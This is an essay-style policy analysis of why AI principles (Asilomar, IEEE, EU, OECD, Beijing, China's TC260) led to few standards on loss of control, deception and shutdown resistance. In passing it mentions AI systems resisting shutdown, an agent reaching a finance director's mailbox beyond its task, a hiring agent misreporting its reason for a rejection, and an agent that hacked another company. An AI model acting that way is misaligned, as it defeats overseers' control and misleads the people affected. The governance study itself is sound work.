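In September 2026, Singapore sought to go beyond voluntary frameworks by proposing a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules and testing standards (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*).

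ASEAN's next steps look more modest. Its 2025 guide recommended that national AI safety institutes talk to each other and share research on alignment, and members have since planned a regional safety network. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) describes Singapore's plans for its turn as ASEAN chair, which emphasise helping smaller firms adopt AI and moving data across borders. But ASEAN took four years to adapt Singapore's 2020 framework and only eight months to adapt the one on generative AI. If it adapts the framework for agents as quickly, whatever IMDA adds to or leaves out of the next version could soon shape the advice for the whole region.

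## Early principles that named advanced AI risks, and why few standards followed

ASEAN left loss of control for "future consideration" in 2025, but other groups had been writing about it since 2016. Their texts offer a test of whether standards neglected autonomy and deception because the early principles did not mention them. If that was the reason, principles that mentioned these risks should have led to standards on them sooner.

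### The Asilomar principles and the IEEE draft

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference in California, and 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed them. Five of the 23 principles concern the longer term. According to these, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities, and should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. Systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity need "strict safety and control measures".

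The 2017 Asilomar principles call for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate". The OECD's 2019 principles contain nothing so explicit. But the Asilomar principles do not specify the measures, and "designed to" leaves out a model that copies itself without being designed to. They also say that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI "to accomplish human-chosen objectives", which is close to the OECD's later phrase "human-defined objectives". Although the Asilomar principles address superintelligence, they still assume that a system's objectives come from people. None of the 23 principles concerns a system that misleads its developers.

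No standards body was responsible for carrying out the Asilomar principles, so the lack of an Asilomar standard is weak evidence about their wording. The IEEE is a better test because it writes standards itself. More than 100 experts contributed to the first draft of its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), and one of their stated goals was to recommend new standards. One of the draft's eight chapters covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly capable AI that can work across many fields, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities.

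The chapter's drafters drew on research arguing that sufficiently capable systems would tend to acquire resources and preserve themselves unless their objectives discouraged it. They recommended, among other things, that:

- systems should be "corrigible", meaning that they let their operators shut them down and modify them, and preferably help
- operators should be able to understand a system's reasoning
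- developers should build secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe
- review boards should oversee projects from the start, and agree in advance which events require a special review, such as rapid self-improvement or a failure of corrigibility

They also came close to describing the problem of deception. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators, they wrote, is not "safe by design", even if restrictions prevent it from doing so. By this measure, blocking the travel-cost agent's access to email, as Singapore's later framework would, is only a fail-safe. The developer should also try to build an agent that would not misuse the access.

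The drafters expected early choices to be hard to undo, and gave an example from programming. The designers of the C language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This saved memory but left programs open to buffer overflows, in which data spills into memory meant for something else. Attackers still exploit this weakness decades later. The drafters were warning about the design of AI systems, but their example also illustrates path dependence.

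### What happened to the IEEE chapter

The second draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, from December 2017, still included the chapter, but the final edition, published in 2019, omitted it. The editors said they could not include it "for timing reasons" and might publish it later, once it had passed review. They gave the same reason for omitting chapters on autonomous weapons and on extended reality, which includes virtual reality.

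Timing is a plausible explanation, since extended reality is not a taboo subject. But the AGI chapter had been in public drafts for more than two years. The reviewers also considered whether each chapter was mature, whether it agreed with IEEE policy, and whether IEEE could stay neutral in areas where it might later work. Any of these criteria could have delayed the chapter on superintelligence, though IEEE does not explain how the reviewers applied them to it. Richard Mallah, one of the chapter committee's two chairs, was also on the initiative's executive committee, so the subject had an advocate there.

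The final edition lists 14 standards projects and credits the initiative's committees with inspiring eight of them. Four came from the committee on personal data, and the other four came from the committees on general principles, research methods, well-being, and affective computing, which deals with technology and emotions. The AGI committee inspired none. Seven of the other twelve subject committees also inspired none, including the law and policy committees, even though both had chapters in the final edition.

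The project that comes closest to the missing chapter has no credited committee. In May 2017 John Havens, the initiative's executive director, submitted the request for IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017). It proposed procedures for measuring and certifying how safely a system can fail, on a scale from weak to strong. This was an ambitious plan for a real test, but the request justified it by the harm that systems can do if they keep operating after a "malfunction". That rationale does not cover the agent that got into the finance director's mailbox, because the agent had not malfunctioned.

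The request predates the OECD principles by two years, so they were not the source of the idea that unsafe systems are broken systems. It also came five months after the draft with the AGI chapter, so Havens and his colleagues could have borrowed the chapter's language about systems that resist being shut down. They used the usual terms of reliability engineering instead. The IEEE's own draft already recommended against shutdown resistance, so nobody had to work around a principle to cover it.

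The working group expected to finish in October 2019, but IEEE approved the standard in May 2024 and published it that July, seven years after approving the project (IEEE, 2024). In November, IEEE approved a follow-on project by the same working group (IEEE, 2024). The standard's official summary still describes it as a baseline for fail-safe mechanisms. An operator could use such a mechanism to stop an agent that was exceeding its instructions, but only if somebody noticed that it was.

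### Softer wording in Brussels and Beijing

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines include a short passage on longer-term concerns. The experts recommended assessing these regularly, because the effects could be large and the developments were uncertain. In a footnote, they gave AGI and superintelligence as possible examples and added that many people considered them unrealistic. The passage is separate from the group's seven requirements, so a drafter working through those one by one would not have seen it.

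In China, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which appeared three days after the OECD's. The last of the 15 principles encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence and calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. Leading universities endorsed the principles, and Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) reported that an industry league including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent took part in the release. But the clause on long-term risks calls for research, which is difficult to turn into a product requirement.

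Three weeks later, a committee set up by China's science ministry published its own eight principles. The last one, in New America's English *Translation* (2019), includes a commitment to research and anticipate risks from "increasingly advanced AI" and to ensure that AI always develops in a direction beneficial to society. The Beijing clause ends with much the same aim. Zeng was one of the committee's seven members, so it is fairly likely that the idea came from the Beijing text or from Zeng directly. The ministry committee's principles left out the terms AGI and superintelligence, which the research academy had used in the Beijing text.

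### China's safety framework

The next step came five years later, in September 2024, when TC260, a Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards, released a general guide to AI risks and countermeasures. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) warns that future AI could acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". TC260 classed this as an ethical risk, next to discrimination and changes in the social order.

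There is no good evidence that this passage came from the Beijing principles. TC260 says the framework is meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government proposed in 2023. Self-replication does not appear in the Beijing text, but by 2024 it had appeared in the White House commitments and the G7 code. Chinese experts could have taken it from either, or from the research literature. The link from the Beijing principles to the ministry's committee is reasonably well supported, but the link from that committee to TC260 is a guess.

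Under one of TC260's countermeasures, developers should keep improving their systems' explanations, which should accurately reflect "the process by which AI systems produce outcomes". This is relevant to deception, although the committee probably did not have it in mind. The hiring agent that gave lack of experience as the reason for a rejection, when it had penalised an employment gap, would not satisfy this measure. TC260 lists the measure as a response to opaque models and gives no way to check whether an explanation is accurate.

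TC260 revised the framework in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, describes a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, with human control at the top. The revised framework also suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations, and it grades AI systems by their level of intelligence, type of application and scale. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, also reports technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life.

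The framework isn't binding, but it quickly led to standards. Sheehan and Singer report that within four months of the first version's release, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and that standards on labelling AI-generated content soon took effect. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. A national standard on generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

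Most of this work concerns problems that were already widespread. According to Sheehan and Singer, China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. The standard on grading risks might formally cover loss of control, but someone would first have to decide how to measure a system's "level of intelligence".

### Whether naming the risks made a difference

| Early text | Advanced AI in that text | Later text from the same institution or country |
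|---|---|---|
| IEEE draft, 2016 | A full chapter | Fail-safe standard, 2024, on malfunctions |
| EU guidelines, April 2019 | A passage outside the seven requirements | AI Act, 2024, with a recital that mentions self-replicating models |
| OECD principles, May 2019 | Nothing specific | Override clause, 2024 |
| Beijing principles, May 2019 | One principle of 15 | TC260's framework, 2024 |

China's early principles mentioned superintelligence and the OECD's did not, but the OECD adopted an override clause at about the same time as China issued a warning about loss of control. Naming the risk early gave no visible head start. The dates are probably similar because ChatGPT and its successors made the subject urgent for everyone in 2023.

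These four cases are a small sample, and they are not independent, because the drafters read one another's work and attended the same summits. The most explicit texts also had the least authority. The Asilomar principles came from a conference and the IEEE chapter never got beyond a draft, while governments adopted the OECD principles, which do not mention superintelligence. A fair test would need a text that was both explicit and official, and in 2019 governments might not have agreed to one.

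The history of the standards bodies also makes it hard to believe that the principles' wording was decisive. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) points out that ISO and the IEC started their joint work on AI in 2017, before most countries had a national AI strategy. Both bodies already had habits, members and priorities when the OECD principles appeared.

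### Slow procedures and weak incentives

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) examines some of these habits. It draws on interviews with 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for rival institutions, and concentrates on standards for fairness in large language models. The interviewees thought the traditional standards bodies had good reputations and sound procedures, but described several obstacles.

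The first reason few standards followed is that they take a long time to write. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. A committee that finished a 36-month project in December 2026 would have settled its scope at the end of 2023, when few people were using agents. Including more people can slow the process further, because newcomers reopen questions on which the others had nearly agreed. One interviewee estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process.

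Firms also have little reason to adopt the resulting standards. Roberts and Ziosi compare AI with railways, where a company that ignores the standard gauge cannot run its trains on other companies' tracks. A language model works just as well without a safety standard, and much of the harm it may cause falls on people outside the firm. Such standards need support from laws, customers or reputation. ISO/IEC 42001 has found some users, but the interviewees considered it an exception. Certificates are also less valuable for models that change every few months.

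The same incentives affect who writes the standards. According to one interviewee, some large technology companies pay people to work on standards 80 hours a week, while civil-society experts struggle to find five hours. Yet interviewees said OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from this work. The FHI report described a similar absence years earlier. Without these companies, a committee would have few members who had seen a frontier model evade its controls, and it might never receive a proposal on the subject.

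Disputes over values are another obstacle. Under a US rule of thumb, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most favoured group's. The Singaporean loan model from the earlier example approved 64% of women and 72% of men, and

64 / 72 ≈ 0.89,

so it would pass. But an interviewee said that it would be illegal in the UK to deploy a standard based on this rule. A committee can thus have a clear number and still be unable to put it in an international standard. One ISO report avoids the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not dealing directly with fairness.

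### Leaving the newest problems to faster bodies

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should focus on "trailing-edge" issues, which people already understand fairly well, and leave "leading-edge" ones to more agile institutions. These bodies would write general standards on process and management, while AI safety institutes and groups such as MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes benchmarks, would write the detailed specifications.

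For example, an ISO standard could require developers to test whether an agent stops when told to. A safety institute would then specify the tasks, the number of runs and when to send the command. It could change these whenever a new kind of agent appeared, without ISO having to revise its standard.

Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. New organisations could replace the old ones, as happened with the internet, but internet companies had a commercial reason to make their networks compatible, and AI companies have less reason to agree on safety. The old organisations could also use their fast-track procedures more often. These procedures would still be slow compared with AI development, and less scrutiny would make it easier for companies to dominate the result.

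The proposed division is sensible, but it moves the hardest questions to institutions with fewer safeguards. Members can also dominate an industry consortium, and a specification from a safety institute would not by itself give a European firm a presumption of conformity. MLCommons has a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the safety institutes' relationships with standards bodies appeared weak. Roberts and Ziosi also give no rule for deciding when a leading-edge issue has become a trailing-edge one, so a committee could put off work on deception indefinitely.

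*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) is much more optimistic about speed. It argues that private standards can respond quickly to new technology because the people who write them work close to it, and because competing standards let everyone learn which practices work best. It cites the internet, mobile networks and encryption as successes. The two papers disagree less than it first appears, because Mueller and Yoo mainly compare private standards with government regulation, which is often even slower, and count industry consortia among the standards bodies.

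But many of the successes involve products that have to work together, which is where Roberts and Ziosi expect standards to do well. The IEEE's fail-safe standard, which took seven years, is closer to what loss of control would need. Mueller and Yoo also distinguish standards from principles, which they think give little practical guidance on developing or using AI. If they are right, better principles would not have saved the committees much work.

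### From fairness to loss of control

Roberts and Ziosi did not design their case study to represent all areas of AI, and some of its findings apply to autonomy and deception better than others do. The findings on procedure probably apply well, because an ISO committee follows the same rules whatever its subject. The findings on incentives probably do too, because a test for shutdown resistance would cost a developer money and would not make its product more compatible with anyone else's.

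Disputes over values are likely to matter less for advanced AI risks than for fairness. People in different countries disagree about what a fair loan decision is, but hardly anyone thinks that an AI agent should lie to its supervisor or copy itself to an outside server. They might still disagree about how much of this behavior to tolerate and how much to give up to prevent it. But the technical problem is probably harder. Researchers had good methods for measuring bias in simple classifiers before language models complicated matters, but they had no comparable body of tests for deception. A study of fairness may therefore overstate how much disputes over values explain the lack of standards for advanced AI risks, and understate how much measurement problems explain it.

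### The lack of tests

The Ada Lovelace Institute used children's car seats to show how detailed a standard can be when people know how to test a product. The US federal standard for them is more than 18,000 words long and specifies the temperature at which to wash the test dummy's clothes. The institute doubted whether anyone could assess the trustworthiness of some AI systems, because they are opaque even to their developers and can behave unexpectedly after testing.

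The IEEE's 2016 chapter recommended that developers contribute to safety research and work out, in theory and in practice, how to make systems understandable. It did not describe how to test whether a system was corrigible. A committee trying to turn the chapter into a standard in 2017 would have had almost nothing to measure and no general-purpose agents to test.

Tests have improved since then but remain limited. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, July 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that evaluations often fail to anticipate how AI performs in the real world. Sheehan and Singer likewise describe the science of measuring AI safety as relatively immature, in China and elsewhere.

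The lack of tests explains the shortage of outcome standards, which set a level of performance, better than it explains the shortage of process standards. The IEEE drafters' review boards did not depend on any new test. A standard could have specified whom developers should appoint, when to involve them and which events should trigger a special review. The IEEE was already writing a process standard on ethical concerns in system design, so it knew how to write one. It could have started a similar project on review boards in 2017, and the lack of tests cannot explain why it did not.

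### Putting present harms first

A more likely reason for that omission is that other problems seemed more urgent. The IEEE's 2019 projects covered children's data, employees' data, biased algorithms, facial analysis and the trustworthiness of news sources, all of which were already affecting people. A committee of volunteers with limited time could reasonably have put these ahead of superintelligence, which many experts thought was decades away or impossible.

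Governments made similar choices. The EU's experts kept long-term concerns out of their seven requirements, and China gave priority to controlling content. These choices suggest a preference, but they don't show that anyone decided against a standard on advanced AI. The preference is also hard to separate from the lack of tests, because a committee is more likely to postpone a risk it cannot measure.

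The preference is easier to defend for 2019 than for 2026. An AI agent in testing has since hacked another company, so unauthorised action by AI is now a present harm. If standards bodies still neglect it, the reason is more likely to be slow procedures and weak incentives than a belief that the problem is far off.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

Most of these causes would result in no standard, so the absence of one cannot show which cause was responsible. The reasons committees gave for their decisions would be more useful evidence.

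| If the records showed that... | the likeliest cause would be |
|---|---|
| A committee rejected a test for deception because it did not fit under "robustness" or "transparency" | Inherited wording |
| A committee wanted such a test but could not find a reliable method | Immature tests |
| Members agreed on a method but not on how much deception to tolerate | Value disputes |
| Work began, but the technology changed before the committee finished | Slow procedures |
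| Nobody proposed a test | Weak incentives, absent experts or other priorities |

Such records are scarce. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards, and no public dataset on who adopts them. The IEEE is a partial exception. It received more than 200 pages of comments on its first draft and more than 300 on its second, and it published the second set unedited in *EADv2 Feedback*. A researcher could check whether readers objected to the AGI chapter, and why. The IEEE reviewers' own notes from 2018 and 2019 would be more valuable, because the comments don't show what those reviewers thought.

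Rejected proposals would be the most direct evidence of why few standards followed. If an engineer had proposed an ISO project on shutdown resistance and a committee had refused, the committee's reasons could settle whether the principles' vague wording was the cause in that case. If a long search found no such proposal, that would count against wording as the cause.

Comparing committees would also help, if they differ mainly in the principles they start from. China's TC260 and Europe's JTC 21 are a poor match because their governments, members and legal duties all differ. It would be better to compare two working groups in the same organisation, with similar experts and deadlines, where only one group's instructions mention loss of control. If only that group wrote a test for loss of control, the wording of its instructions would probably be part of the reason. A standards body could arrange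 this fairly easily by giving two groups different instructions for a preliminary draft, before either was committed to a standard.
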